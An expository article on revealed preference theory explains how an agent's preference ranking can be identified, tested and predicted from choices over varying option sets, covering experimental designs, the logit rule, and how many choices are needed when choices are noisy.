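# Identifying an agent's preferences from choices when the option set varies

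## Choices, option sets and preferences

Economists and decision theorists often infer an agent's preferences from its choices. This method, called revealed preference, assumes that someone who takes one thing when another was available ranks the thing taken at least as high. The inference therefore depends on which options were available. Suppose Ann takes an apple from a bowl. If the only other fruit was a pear, an observer learns that she ranks apples at least as high as pears, but learns nothing about peaches. If the bowl also held a peach, the observer learns that she ranks apples at least as high as peaches too. An observer who doesn't know what else was in the bowl learns almost nothing about her tastes, because the apple may have been the only fruit there.

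The problem is then to determine how many such choices the observer needs to see, and from which bowls, before only one account of Ann's preferences fits them.

### Definitions with three options

The *option set* is everything available to the agent on one occasion. Economists also call it a menu or, for a shopper with a fixed sum to spend, a budget set. *Choice data* are a list of pairs, each giving an option set and what the agent chose from it. If Ann chooses an apple when she could also have had a pear, the pair is ({apple, pear}, apple). If a peach was available too, the pair is ({apple, pear, peach}, apple).

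A *ranking* is a strict order of all the options from best to worst, without ties. Three fruits allow six rankings. A ranking *rationalizes* choice data if an agent who had it, and who always took the highest-ranked option available, could have made exactly those choices. Ann's apple leaves three of the six standing when it comes from the smaller bowl, and two when it comes from the larger one:

| Ranking, best first | Apple from {apple, pear} | Apple from {apple, pear, peach} |
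|---|---|---|
| apple, pear, peach | fits | fits |
| apple, peach, pear | fits | fits |
| peach, apple, pear | fits | does not fit |
| peach, pear, apple | does not fit | does not fit |
| pear, apple, peach | does not fit | does not fit |
| pear, peach, apple | does not fit | does not fit |

A preference ranking can rationalize choices that most people would call foolish. In *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, Border (2012) imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers, who takes $1001 when the alternative is $1 but takes $2 when all three sums are on offer. The ranking $2, $1001, $1, from best to worst, rationalizes these choices.

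Some choice data fit no ranking without ties. If Ann takes the apple from the bowl of three and then the pear from a bowl with just an apple and a pear, her first choice implies that she ranks apples above pears, and her second implies the reverse. Allowing ties can resolve the conflict. A *weak preference* is a relation that ranks one option at least as high as another, so two options can tie. (Theorists usually also require that it compare every pair and that it be transitive, meaning that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z.) If Ann is indifferent between apples and pears and likes both better than peaches, she might take either of them on either occasion.

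Whether indifference can explain Ann's choices depends on what the observer has seen. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013), in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, contrast two traditions. Abstract choice theory mostly assumes that the observer sees every option the agent would have been content to take. Empirical work on consumers assumes that the observer sees one option the agent took, though others might have been just as good. If the record shows every option Ann would have been content to take, then even preferences that allow indifference can't explain her two choices. If the apple was among her best options in the bowl of three, it must still be among her best when the peach is gone, but the record shows only the pear. If the record shows just one option she took each time, indifference can explain both choices.

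Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a consumer who was indifferent between all bundles of goods could have made any purchases, so the claim that some weak preference lies behind a set of purchases is consistent with any purchases at all. The observer therefore has to restrict the admissible preferences. Economists often assume that consumers prefer more of every good to less. Assuming that consumers are never indifferent between two different bundles also works, and is the simplest place to start.

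### Testing, identification and prediction

*Testing* checks whether any admissible preference rationalizes the observed choices. *Identification* requires that exactly one does. *Prediction* is working out what the data imply about a choice the observer has not yet seen. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, studied all three for consumer purchases, calling them consistency, recoverability and extrapolation. They are easy to confuse because knowing an agent's full ranking would settle all three questions.

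With less evidence, choices can pass the test without identifying the agent's preferences. Suppose Ann has taken an apple from {apple, pear} and another from {apple, peach}. Her choices pass the test because the ranking apple, pear, peach rationalizes them, but the ranking apple, peach, pear does too, so identification fails. The preferences that rationalize the data make up the *identified set*, and *underdetermination* occurs when this set has more than one member. The observer can still predict some of Ann's choices. Both rankings put the apple first, so she should take the apple from a bowl of all three fruits, even though she has never faced that choice. But the rankings disagree about pear and peach, so the observer can't predict what she will take from {pear, peach}. A prediction requires the preferences in the identified set to agree only about the choice being predicted.

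Any single choice passes the test. Any number of choices also passes if no two of the option sets share an option, because no later choice can then conflict with an earlier one. Passing is therefore informative only if the option sets overlapped enough for the agent to have failed.

Even a demanding test leaves much about an agent's preferences open. Afriat's theorem, which Sydney Afriat published in 1967 and which is the best-known result in the field, shows this for a consumer who buys bundles of goods at known prices. It assumes only that near every bundle lies another bundle the consumer likes better. As Dziewulski and colleagues present the theorem, if any such preference rationalizes a finite list of purchases, then so does a continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function. (A utility function assigns each option a number, higher for better. Concave means, roughly, that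 the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding mixture of their utilities.) So no finite list of purchases can prove that such a consumer's true utility is not concave, and finding a well-behaved utility function that fits the purchases does not establish that the consumer's own utility has the same properties.

Identification also depends on which preferences the observer allows at the outset. Suppose Ann takes the apple from the bowl of three and the peach from {pear, peach}. If the observer rules out ties, only one ranking fits these choices: apple, peach, pear. If the observer allows ties and the record shows only the fruit Ann took, not others she liked equally well, four weak preferences fit the same choices, because either or both of the two steps in that ranking might be a tie. A claim that the data identify Ann's preference is therefore incomplete without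 a statement of which preferences were allowed.

### What a data point must record

Each data point must record the option chosen and the conditions of the choice, above all the option set. Researchers rarely observe the option set directly. For market purchases they can calculate it, because the shopper could have bought any bundle that cost no more than their income. As Border notes, economists often record only the prices and the bundle bought, not income. This works if the shopper spends everything, because the bill then equals the income. If the shopper spends only half, the option set is larger than the one calculated from the bill, and a researcher who relies on the bill will miss some of the bundles the shopper turned down.

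The record should also make clear what counts as one choice. Border gives the example of a man who eats at the same cafeteria every day and has the burrito on Monday, the pasta on Tuesday and the sushi on Wednesday. These might be three choices from one menu. No fixed strict ranking fits them, so the observer must suppose that he is indifferent between the dishes or that something about him changes from day to day. Or they might be a single choice of a plan for the week, "burrito, then pasta, then sushi", which many different preferences over plans would rationalize. At the extreme, a whole life could be described as one choice of a very detailed plan, and Border remarks that almost nothing useful follows from a single observation of that sort.

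The example illustrates a trade-off in how finely an observer describes the options. The finer the descriptions, the less often the same option recurs. This protects the hypothesis of a stable preference from refutation, but it also prevents the observer from identifying that preference. Coarser descriptions give more comparable choices but increase the risk that the agent cared about something the observer left out, such as what he ate the day before.

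A choice can depend on other conditions, such as the agent's beliefs about the options, its earlier choices, and which options it noticed (the consideration set). In the simplest models, none of these makes a difference.

### Choice probabilities and the logit rule

A person who faces the same option set repeatedly does not always choose the same option. An observer who sees many of these choices can record a *choice probability*, which is how often the agent chooses a given option from a given option set. The term also covers the share of people who choose an option when many people each choose once from the same set.

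To get from probabilities back to preferences, the observer needs a rule that connects the two. The *logit rule* is a common one. It makes an option's probability proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P(x from A) = exp(u(x)) / Σ exp(u(y)), where the sum runs over every option y in the option set A.

If the apple has a utility of 1 and the pear has a utility of 0, their exponentials are about 2.72 and 1, so Ann takes the apple with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or about 73 per cent. She would take it about 95 per cent of the time if its utility were 3, and half the time if the two utilities were equal.

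An observer can run the calculation backwards. From shares of 73 and 27 per cent, the natural logarithm of 73/27 gives a utility difference of about 1. The shares determine only the difference, since utilities of 11 and 10 would produce the same shares as 1 and 0. A ranking would show only that Ann prefers the apple to the pear, not by how much. But the size of the difference depends on the assumed choice rule, and if Ann's choices follow another rule, her 73 per cent corresponds to a different utility difference, or to none.

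The logit rule also has to be tested differently. It gives every available option some chance of selection, so no single choice can refute it, and the observer has to compare frequencies across option sets. If 73 per cent of a crowd choose the apple, each person may still be consistent, with 73 in every hundred always taking the apple and the other 27 always taking the pear. Random utility models, in which each choice maximizes a ranking drawn from a fixed distribution, cover both this case and that of an individual whose choices vary.

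### From consumer budgets to arbitrary option sets

The approach began in 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed starting from consumers' purchases. Earlier economists had derived demand from utility, which nobody could observe. Suppose a consumer buys batch A on one occasion and a different batch, B, on another. If B would have cost no more than A at the prices on the first occasion, the consumer could have bought B but chose A instead. Samuelson required only that the same consumer not also choose B over A in this way. Theorists call this requirement the weak axiom of revealed preference.

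Samuelson's proposal turned out to be nearly equivalent to utility theory, although it had looked like a replacement for it. *Probabilising the consumer*, a paper on the history of demand theory, credits Samuelson with showing in 1950 that the two approaches are interchangeable for a consumer who obeys a stronger version of the axiom.

Samuelson's reasoning doesn't depend on prices. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1959 that the appeal of the weak axiom comes from thinking about choices between two things and has no connection with the special shape of budget sets. He suggested that the theory would be much simpler if it covered choices from every finite set of options. Richter (1966), in *Revealed Preference Theory*, allowed any collection of option sets, whether or not it included every pair or triple. Nishimura and colleagues trace the abstract setting used in most modern choice theory to the work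 of Arrow and Richter.

Arrow's version is hard to apply to real data because it requires choices from every finite subset of the alternatives. Nobody has observed an agent make all of those choices, and shoppers in markets choose from budget sets, not pairs. Border concludes that theorems requiring so much are useless for testing. He also reports Amartya Sen's reply that even a researcher who uses only budget sets observes just a few of the infinitely many that exist. An axiom about budget choices is therefore still an assumption about unobserved choices, and it is hard to say why one should assume it only for budgets. This is a fair defense of the assumption, but it does not supply the missing observations. Richter's framework avoids the difficulty because it works with whichever option sets the observer has. This also makes it suitable for identification, since the observer can ask what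 a particular list of option sets would reveal and which additional set would help.

### Two readings of preference

Economists can use Samuelson's method without deciding what a preference is, and theorists have understood the word in two ways. Some take "Ann prefers apples to pears" to summarize a pattern in her behavior, namely that she takes the apple when both are available. Others take it to describe a state of mind that explains why she takes the apple.

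On the summary reading, the observer has identified Ann's preferences once they can say what she would take from every option set. Two hypotheses that agree on all these choices describe the same preference. Border reads Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer as holding a view of this kind, that preferences are theoretical conveniences rather than real mental states.

On the mental reading, the observer infers a mental state from the choice it is supposed to cause, which requires the further premise that the state does govern the choice. This premise can fail, as when someone chooses by tossing a coin. Border says that, if offered a holiday in Cork or in Ayr, he might have no feeling that relates the two, which he distinguishes from feeling indifferent between them. If he then went to Cork, an observer could not tell from the trip whether he preferred Cork, was indifferent, or had no feeling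 that related the two. The mental reading treats this as a real question that the choice leaves unanswered, whereas on the summary reading the three cases differ only if the difference shows up in some other choice.

Border's position falls between the two. He thinks that the feeling of preference is real, that even small children can put it into words, and that the burden of proof lies with those who deny that it guides choice. Yet he also says that if neuroscientists claimed to measure his utility and the measure failed to predict his choices, he would insist that they had measured something else. That makes choice the final test of what counts as a preference, which is hard to reconcile with a strictly mental reading.

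The disagreement matters in practice when someone wants to use preferences to judge a policy. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, whose work Border cites, distinguish wanting from liking, since a person may want a thing and get no pleasure from it. If choices reveal wants, a policymaker can learn from a perfectly identified ranking what people would take, but giving it to them may not make them better off.

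## Which choices settle a ranking

We assume for now that Ann has a fixed ranking without ties, that she always takes the highest-ranked option on offer, and that the observer knows every option set. Each informative choice then eliminates some possible rankings, and the observer can work out in advance which option sets would leave only one ranking once Ann has chosen from them.

### Inference by elimination

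If Ann takes x from an option set, she ranks x above everything else in the set. A choice from five options therefore yields four comparisons, all involving x, but doesn't show how she ranks the other four options against each other. Transitivity can add comparisons, even between options that Ann never faced together.

These comparisons form a *partial order*, a transitive relation that puts some options above others and may leave some pairs unranked. A ranking rationalizes Ann's choices exactly when it agrees with all the comparisons, so the identified set consists of every ranking that extends the partial order. By Szpilrajn's theorem, the unranked pairs can always be filled in without creating a cycle, so at least one such ranking exists. Nishimura and colleagues use this theorem in their general account of revealed preference.

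If the partial order doesn't rank x against y, some of the rankings consistent with it put x higher and others put y higher. The data therefore identify Ann's ranking only if they determine the order of every pair, directly or by transitivity. Transitivity can't determine the order of two adjacent options in her ranking, because that would require a third option between them. So for each option except the last, the observer must have seen Ann choose it from a set that also contained the next one down. Those choices are also sufficient, because the order of every other pair follows by transitivity.

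The partial order also determines which unseen choices the observer can predict. If one option in a new set ranks above all the others, Ann will take it. If no option does, the remaining rankings lead to different choices.

Take four options, a, b, c and d, and write abcd for the ranking that puts a first and d last. There are 24 possible rankings and 11 option sets that offer a real choice (six pairs, four triples and the full set). Suppose Ann's ranking is abcd and the observer sees four choices in this order:

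| Ann's choice | Rankings left | Unseen choices the observer can predict |
|---|---|---|
| a from {a, b, c, d} | 6, all with a first | a from each pair and triple that contains it |
| b from {b, c} | 3 (abcd, abdc, adbc) | the same as before |
| b from {b, c, d} | 2 (abcd, abdc) | the same, and b from {b, d} |
| c from {c, d} | 1 (abcd) | all of them |

The first choice eliminates 18 rankings and makes six of the ten unseen choices predictable. The second halves the remaining rankings but yields no new prediction, because although Ann won't take c from {b, c, d}, she might take either b or d. Her third choice shows which one she takes. It also repeats the comparison between b and c, so an observer who had asked about {b, c, d} first could have left out {b, c}.

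These option sets work well for Ann because her favorites happen to be a and then b. If her ranking were dabc, she would take d from {a, b, c, d}, from {b, c, d} and from {c, d}, and the last two choices would add no information to the first. From {b, c} she would take b. The observer would then know that d ranks first and that b ranks above c, but not how a ranks relative to b and c, so three rankings would remain possible.

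### Fixed designs need every pair

A fixed design is a list of option sets that the observer draws up before seeing any choice. To identify Ann's ranking, whatever it is, the design must contain every pair of options.

To see why, suppose two agents rank all the other options above x and y, in the same order, but one ranks x above y and the other ranks y above x. If an option set contains anything besides x and y, both agents choose the same one of those other options. If it contains only one option, there is nothing to choose. Their choices therefore differ only when the set is {x, y}. A design that leaves out this pair would produce identical data from both agents, so it can't identify either ranking. Since x and y could be any two options, the design needs all the pairs.

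All the pairs are also sufficient, because Ann's choice from each one shows directly which of the two options she ranks higher. A fixed design for finding the whole ranking therefore doesn't need larger sets. With four options, an observer could ask about all four triples and the full set and still be unable to tell abcd from abdc, because Ann chooses her second-lowest option only when the lowest is the only alternative.

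Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, uses the same fact about the two lowest options to work out which option sets an observer can't omit. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, so it helps to know when fewer are enough. An observer can ask fewer questions by picking each option set based on earlier choices, or by seeking less than the full ranking.

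### Questions about part of a ranking

A seller may only want to know Ann's favorite product, and an economist may only want to know whether her preferences fit a theory. Healy and Leo (2022), in *Minimal Experiments*, give a method for finding the option sets needed to answer such questions. They group rankings that give the same answer into a *type*. A design *separates* two rankings if they lead to different choices from at least one of its option sets. To answer the question, a design has to separate every two rankings of different types.

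Ten options have more than 3.6 million rankings, so checking every pair of rankings would be impractical. Healy and Leo show that the observer needs to check only neighbors, which are rankings that differ by a swap of two adjacent options, such as abcd and acbd. They draw a graph with a point for each ranking and a line between neighbors, and they label each line with the option sets that separate its two rankings. These are the sets that contain both swapped options and nothing that ranks above them.

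With three options the graph is a ring of six rankings. The table goes around it once and shows which neighbors give different answers to two simple questions:

| Neighbors | Option sets that separate them | Different answers to "is a best?" | Different answers to "is a worst?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc and acb | {b, c} | no | no |
| acb and cab | {a, c}, {a, b, c} | yes | no |
| cab and cba | {a, b} | no | yes |
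| cba and bca | {b, c}, {a, b, c} | no | no |
| bca and bac | {a, c} | no | yes |
| bac and abc | {a, b}, {a, b, c} | yes | no |

Healy and Leo's main theorem states that, if Ann might have any ranking, a design answers a question if and only if it separates every pair of neighbors of different types. The design clearly has to separate these pairs, but it is surprising that doing so is enough.

The proof starts from a design that fails to separate some two rankings, P and Q, of different types. P can be turned into Q by swapping adjacent options one pair at a time, using only pairs that P and Q order differently and swapping each pair once. P and Q lead to the same choice from any option set in the design, say x, so both rank x above everything else in that set. The swaps don't change the order of options that P and Q order the same way, so x stays above the rest of the set throughout. Every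 ranking along the way therefore leads to the same choices as P. Since P and Q are of different types, at least one swap must turn a ranking into a neighbor of a different type, and the design fails to separate those two neighbors. A design that separates all neighbors of different types therefore separates all rankings of different types.

Healy and Leo illustrate the method with plates of eggs and bacon, after a 1951 experiment in which Stephen Rousseas and Albert Hart asked people to rank three such plates. Suppose plate a has three eggs and three pieces of bacon, b has one egg and two pieces, and c has two eggs and one piece. The observer wants to test whether the subject prefers more food to less. Someone who does must rank a first, so the observer needs to find out whether the subject ranks a first. The table shows two lines that a design has to cover, and {a, b, c} is a label on both,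 so one choice from all three plates is enough.

Suppose a has two eggs and two pieces of bacon, b has three eggs and one piece, and c has one egg and three pieces. The observer wants to test whether the subject's preferences are convex, which here means that she likes an even mixture of two plates better than the worse of the two. Plate a is halfway between b and c, so convexity requires that she not rank a last. Again a design has two lines to cover, but each has only one label, so the observer has to offer both {a, b} and {a, c}. The subject passes if she takes a at least once. Asking only for her favorite among all three plates would not be enough, because someone who takes b might rank a second or last.

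An observer who assumes convexity without testing it can identify the ranking from the choices in {a, b, c} and {b, c}, because only abc, acb, bac and cab remain possible. An observer who also wants to test the assumption needs the choices from all three pairs, the same sets needed without the assumption.

Assumptions of this kind can remove every ranking between two types, leaving no neighbors of different types to check. With four options, the observer might know that Ann ranks a either first or last. Moving a from the top to the bottom takes three swaps, and the assumption excludes the rankings in between. Healy and Leo draw a new line between two remaining rankings whenever no other remaining ranking lies on a shortest route between them, and they show that the theorem then holds for the new graph.

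The method can also measure how likely someone thinks an event is. The subject chooses between $10 if the event happens, $10 if it doesn't, and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of $10. A subject who only wants the best chance of the money can't rank the lottery last, because the event and its opposite can't both be more than 60 per cent likely. A single choice shows whether the subject's probability is below 40 per cent, above 60 per cent or in between. A list of 50 such choices with different lotteries measures the probability to the nearest percentage point. The usual list, which compares the lottery only with a bet on the event, needs 100 choices to do the same.

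### Getting an answer without learning more

A design that answers the observer's question may also reveal things the observer didn't ask about, as both of the eggs-and-bacon tests do. The choice from {a, b, c} shows whether a is best, but when a isn't, it also shows whether b or c is. This matters if the observer has promised to collect no more personal information than necessary.

Some questions have no design that answers them without revealing something else about the ranking. To find out whether a is worst, the observer must separate bac from bca, which only {a, c} can do. But {a, c} also separates acb from cab, and a is not worst in either of them. The question "is a best?" has a similar problem. To separate abc from bac, the observer needs {a, b} or {a, b, c}. The first also separates cab from cba, and the second also separates bca from cba, although a is not best in any of these three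 rankings. The question "which option is best?" does have an exact design, since a single choice from the full set answers it and reveals nothing else.

Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2021), in *Constrained preference elicitation*, consider a planner who wants to learn only Ann's type and needs her to report it honestly. Her reward depends on her report and on a random device, and she may have her own view of how likely each outcome of the device is. They show that the planner can elicit the types if and only if there is a list of option sets such that two rankings belong to the same type exactly when they lead to the same choices from every set on the list.

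Kumar proves that a question has an exact design if and only if it meets four conditions. First, any two rankings with the same answer must be linked by a series of adjacent swaps that never change the answer. Second, if swapping x and y changes the answer when a third option, z, is just above them, it must also change the answer when z is just below them, because a set that separates the first two rankings has to exclude z and so separates the other two. Third, whether the answer depends on the order of x and y can't depend on the order of two other adjacent options elsewhere in the ranking. Fourth, if the answer changes when x and y swap above z but not when they swap below it, the observer needs a set that includes x, y and z, and the answer must vary with everything else that this set reveals. When an exact design exists, the smallest one is unique, and every other exact design contains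 it.

Kumar applies this to shortlists. Suppose a company wants to know which of its products Ann finds acceptable, meaning that she prefers them to an outside option such as receiving nothing. To keep the list short, it asks for her best two acceptable products in no particular order. Suppose the products are a, b and c, and she finds all three acceptable. If she ranks them abc, her shortlist is {a, b}, and if she ranks them acb, it is {a, c}. To distinguish these cases by her choices, the company needs an option set that contains b and c but not a. But if she ranks the products bca or cba, her shortlist is {b, c} either way, and her choice from that set would show which of the two rankings she has. So any design that reveals the shortlist sometimes also reveals the order of the products on it, which the company did not want to know.

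The same problem arises whenever the company asks for the best k acceptable products and k is more than one but less than the number of products. Kumar proves a broader result about shortlist rules that include only acceptable products, never include a product while leaving out a better one, give an empty list only when nothing is acceptable, and treat all products alike. Only two such rules have an exact design. The first lists Ann's favorite acceptable product, which she reveals by choosing from all the products and the outside option together. The second lists all the acceptable products, which she reveals by choosing between each product and the outside option. The company can get an honest list under the second rule by drawing one product at random, then giving Ann that product if she listed it and the outside option if she didn't. Whichever product is drawn, she does best if her list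 was truthful.

It is still sometimes possible to ask for a person's top two. Healy and Leo also consider designs in which the subject names her best two options from a set and receives one of them, each with probability one half. If she accepts those odds, she has no reason to lie. But suppose a coin decides, and heads gives her whichever of the two comes first in the alphabet. If her ranking is bac and she truthfully names a and b, she gets a on heads. Naming b and c would get her b on heads, which she prefers, so she would be tempted to lie if she suspected that the coin usually lands heads. Kumar's impossibility result concerns rewards that must make honesty the best policy whatever the subject believes about the coin. Azrieli and colleagues likewise find that a planner can elicit more kinds of information when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

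### Testing whether any ranking fits

So far the observer has assumed that Ann has a ranking. Testing that assumption requires different evidence. Samuelson's weak axiom extends easily from purchases to any option sets. It requires that if Ann takes x from a set that contains a different option y, she never takes y from a set that contains x.

The weak axiom does not always guarantee that a ranking fits an agent's choices. Suppose Ann takes a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. She has faced each pair only once, so she has never reversed a choice, but no ranking can put a above b, b above c and c above a. Richter's congruence condition rules out such cycles. Say that Ann's choices lead from x to y if she took x from a set that contained y, or if a chain of such choices connects them. Congruence requires that if her choices lead from x to y, and she chooses y from a set that contains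 x, she also chooses x from that set. If she takes just one option from each set, this means that no chain of choices through other options leads back to its starting point.

Richter's theorem, as Nishimura and colleagues state it, applies when the record shows every option Ann would have been content to take. Her choices then satisfy congruence if and only if there is a complete and transitive weak preference whose best options in each set are exactly the ones she chose.

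When there are finitely many options and Ann takes one each time, the observer can run the test by building a ranking from the top down, as *Bounded rationality* (2021) describes. The observer puts first an option that Ann never passed over for another, then puts second an option that she never passed over for any of those still left, and so on. If at some stage she has passed over every remaining option for another remaining one, her choices contain a cycle and no ranking fits. The procedure also shows whether the data identify her ranking. They do if there is exactly one candidate at every stage. In the four-option example, after Ann's third choice, a is the only candidate for first place and b the only one for second, but c and d are both candidates for third.

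The weak axiom is sufficient for a ranking when the data are rich enough. Arrow proved this for choices from every finite set of options, and Sen showed in 1971 that choices from all the pairs and triples are enough. Suppose Ann takes one option from each set, and her choices from pairs form a cycle, with x over y, y over z, and z over x. She must take something from {x, y, z}. If she takes x, she has chosen it with z available, but she chose z from {x, z}, which violates the weak axiom. The same happens if she takes y or z, so there are no cycles of three. Any longer cycle could be shortened to a cycle of three, because Ann has also chosen between the options that are not next to each other in it, and each of those choices creates a shorter cycle. Her choices from pairs therefore form a ranking, and the weak axiom ensures that her choices from all larger sets agree with it.

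An observer who assumes that a ranking exists can ignore the triples, since the pairs identify it. But the triples are useful for testing that assumption. Suppose someone chooses at random, with every available option equally likely. Their choices from the three pairs will fit some ranking three times out of four. If they also choose from the triple, all their choices will fit a ranking only one time in four.

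Identifying a ranking from as few choices as possible can leave no way to test whether the choices are consistent. In the four-option example, the observer could have identified Ann's ranking from just {a, b, c, d}, {b, c, d} and {c, d}. Each set after the first leaves out the option Ann had just chosen, so no later choice could have contradicted an earlier one. An agent who picked at random would also have seemed to have a definite ranking. Ann could have contradicted herself only in the choice from {b, c}, which was redundant for identification because the observer had already seen her choose b from {b, c, d}. People do sometimes violate these axioms, and an observer who offers no redundant choices will not detect it.

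### How people infer preferences from choices

People make similar inferences about each other, using what the other person turned down. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, give the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If it was the only box with an eggplant sandwich, she probably likes eggplant. But if it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have ordered it for the cookie. Her choice alone shows only that she ranks this box above the others. To infer how she feels about eggplant, an observer must also assume something about how a box's value to her depends on its contents.

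Jern and colleagues assume that the utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of the items in it, and that people choose by the logit rule. The observer starts with a probability distribution over the utilities and updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing a choice. In one worked example, each item has a utility of 1 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4, so the expected utility of item X is 1.40 before any choice. If someone chooses X over A, the expected utility of X rises to 1.51. If they turn down both A and B, it rises to 1.56. If every option includes X, it stays at 1.40, because the person would have received X whatever they chose.

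They tested this account on 85 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student received 47 cards, each showing the options that someone had faced and the option they chose, which always included item X. For 43 of the students, the items were pieces of candy, and they ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. For the other 42, the items were electric shocks at different places on the body, and they judged how well the person tolerated X. The researchers excluded five students whose rankings were far from everyone else's.

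They compared the students' average order with the orders four models predicted. One model used the expected utility of X, and another used the probability that X had the highest utility of all the items. The other two each used only part of Bayes' rule. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the model ordered the cards as the students did and −1 means it ordered them in reverse.

| Cards ordered by | Candy | Shocks |
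|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of X | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability that X has the highest utility | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| How likely the choice would be if X had the highest utility | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| How unlikely the choice was overall | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Inferring from a choice that someone likes X best requires comparing how likely the choice would be if they did with how likely it would be otherwise. The last two models fail because they don't make this comparison. One uses only the first probability, so it treats taking X as strong evidence even when X is the only option and everyone would take it. The other uses only how unlikely the choice was overall, so it treats picking one bag out of four as strong evidence even when all four contain X.

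The students departed from the better models in one respect, by treating a choice among several bags that all contained X as slightly better evidence of liking X than a "choice" with only one bag on offer, although neither reveals anything about X. They also agreed with each other less about shocks than about candy. The average correlation between one student's order and the group's was 0.90 for candy and 0.76 for shocks. The high correlations in the table are with group averages, so they don't show that each student reasoned as the models do. In a later experiment, Jern and colleagues found that participants did not expect other people to choose the best option every time.

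## Why more options require more evidence

Three options allow six rankings. In general, n options allow n! rankings (n factorial, or n × (n − 1) × … × 1), because any of the n can come first, any of the others second, and so on. Five options allow 120 rankings and ten allow 3,628,800. A choice from the full set shows only which option comes first, so (n − 1)! rankings remain, which is 2 for three options, 24 for five and 362,880 for ten. Many more rankings remain with ten options than with three, even though the choice eliminates nine-tenths of them rather than two-thirds.

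### How many questions a ranking takes

An observer who has to write the questions in advance must ask about all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In an *adaptive design*, each question can depend on the answers so far, so the observer can skip any pair whose order already follows by transitivity.

One adaptive method adds options to the ranking one at a time. Suppose the observer knows that Ann ranks apples first, pears second and peaches third, and now wants to place plums. Plums could go in any of four places. If Ann takes a plum over a pear, only the top two places remain, and a choice between a plum and an apple decides between them. If she takes the pear, a choice between a plum and a peach decides between the bottom two. In general, the kth option has k possible places and each question can roughly halve them, so the observer needs log2(k) questions, rounded up, to place it.

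No method that uses only pairs can do much better. A question about a pair has two possible answers, and at least one of them leaves half or more of the remaining rankings possible. In the worst case, at least n!/2^q rankings therefore remain after q questions, so narrowing them to one takes at least log2(n!) questions.

| Options | All pairs | Adaptive pairs: the least that could suffice in the worst case | Adaptive pairs: adding one option at a time, at most | Choosing repeatedly from what remains |
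|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 22 | 25 | 9 |
| 20 | 190 | 62 | 69 | 19 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 525 | 573 | 99 |

Going from 10 options to 100 multiplies the number of pairs by 110, but the adaptive minimum only by about 24. A lucky observer who guessed Ann's ranking of ten options correctly could use fewer questions than the minimum, confirming the ranking with nine, one for each pair of adjacent options.

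In the last column, Ann takes her favorite from the full set, then her favorite from what remains, and so on until she chooses between the last two. Nine of these choices can replace at least 22 questions about pairs because a choice from a larger set can carry more information. Information is measured in *bits*, where one bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. A choice from k options has k possible outcomes, so it carries at most log2(k) bits. For ten options, the nine choices carry log2(10) + log2(9) + … + log2(2) bits, which is log2(10!), or 21.8. The pairwise questions must supply the same 21.8 bits, at no more than one bit each.

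Larger sets therefore reduce the number of choices the observer records, but they may not reduce Ann's work. If she finds her favorite among k options by comparing two at a time, she makes k − 1 comparisons. If she starts over for each choice, her nine choices take 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 comparisons, the same as the number of pairs.

### Allowing for mistakes

These counts assume that Ann never takes the option she ranks lower. Suppose she takes the option she prefers only 60 per cent of the time. The observer can offer her the same pair repeatedly and infer that she prefers the option she chooses more often, but this inference will sometimes be wrong.

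Hoeffding's inequality limits the risk that the majority of an agent's choices will mislead the observer. If each of m independent trials succeeds with probability p, the chance that the share of successes falls short of p by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²). Here the agent picks the better option with probability 0.6, and the majority can mislead the observer only if that option's share of the choices is 0.5 or less. So t is 0.1 and the risk is at most exp(−0.02m). This bound falls to 5 per cent when m reaches ln(20)/0.02, or about 150 repetitions.

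Ten options form 45 pairs. If the observer accepted a 5 per cent risk of error on each pair, about two pairs would be ranked wrongly on average. To keep the risk of any error at all to 5 per cent, the observer can accept a risk of 0.05/45, or 1 in 900, on each pair, because the chance that at least one pair is wrong is no more than the sum of the separate risks. Each pair then needs ln(900)/0.02, or about 340, repetitions. The full ranking therefore takes about 15,300 choices, whereas 45 would be enough if Ann made no mistakes.

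Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and an exact calculation gives figures nearer to 70 and 230. The inequality also requires the repetitions to be independent. If Ann remembers her last answer and repeats it, the observer may learn little more from 150 answers than from one.

An adaptive design still helps. Adding ten options one at a time takes at most 25 comparisons, so each can carry a 1 in 500 risk of error, which requires about 310 repetitions per comparison. The total is about 7,800 choices, roughly half as many as comparing every pair requires.

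The number of repetitions needed per pair depends much more on how close the options are than on how many pairs there are. With 100 options, which form 4,950 pairs, the observer would need about 575 repetitions per pair, less than twice as many as with ten options. But identifying the better option in a single pair takes 10 repetitions if the agent chooses it 90 per cent of the time, 150 if the agent chooses it 60 per cent of the time and 600 if the figure is 55 per cent.

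Adding options can also reduce the difference in utility between neighbors in the ranking. Suppose Ann follows the logit rule and her options are spread evenly over a utility range of 4. With five options, neighbors are 1 apart, so she chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time and an observer needs 29 repetitions to identify which she prefers. With 41 options, neighbors are 0.1 apart, so she chooses the better one 52.5 per cent of the time and the observer needs about 2,400 repetitions.

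Ranking each pair of options using only the choices between those two wastes some of the evidence, since choices from other pairs also bear on their order. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) study an observer who pools all the choices and looks for the preference that conflicts with the fewest of them. They assume that the pairs are drawn at random and that the agent is more likely to choose the better option, though the observer doesn't need to know how much more likely. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, this estimate approaches the true preference as the number of choices grows, even with infinitely many options.

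### Predicting most of Ann's choices

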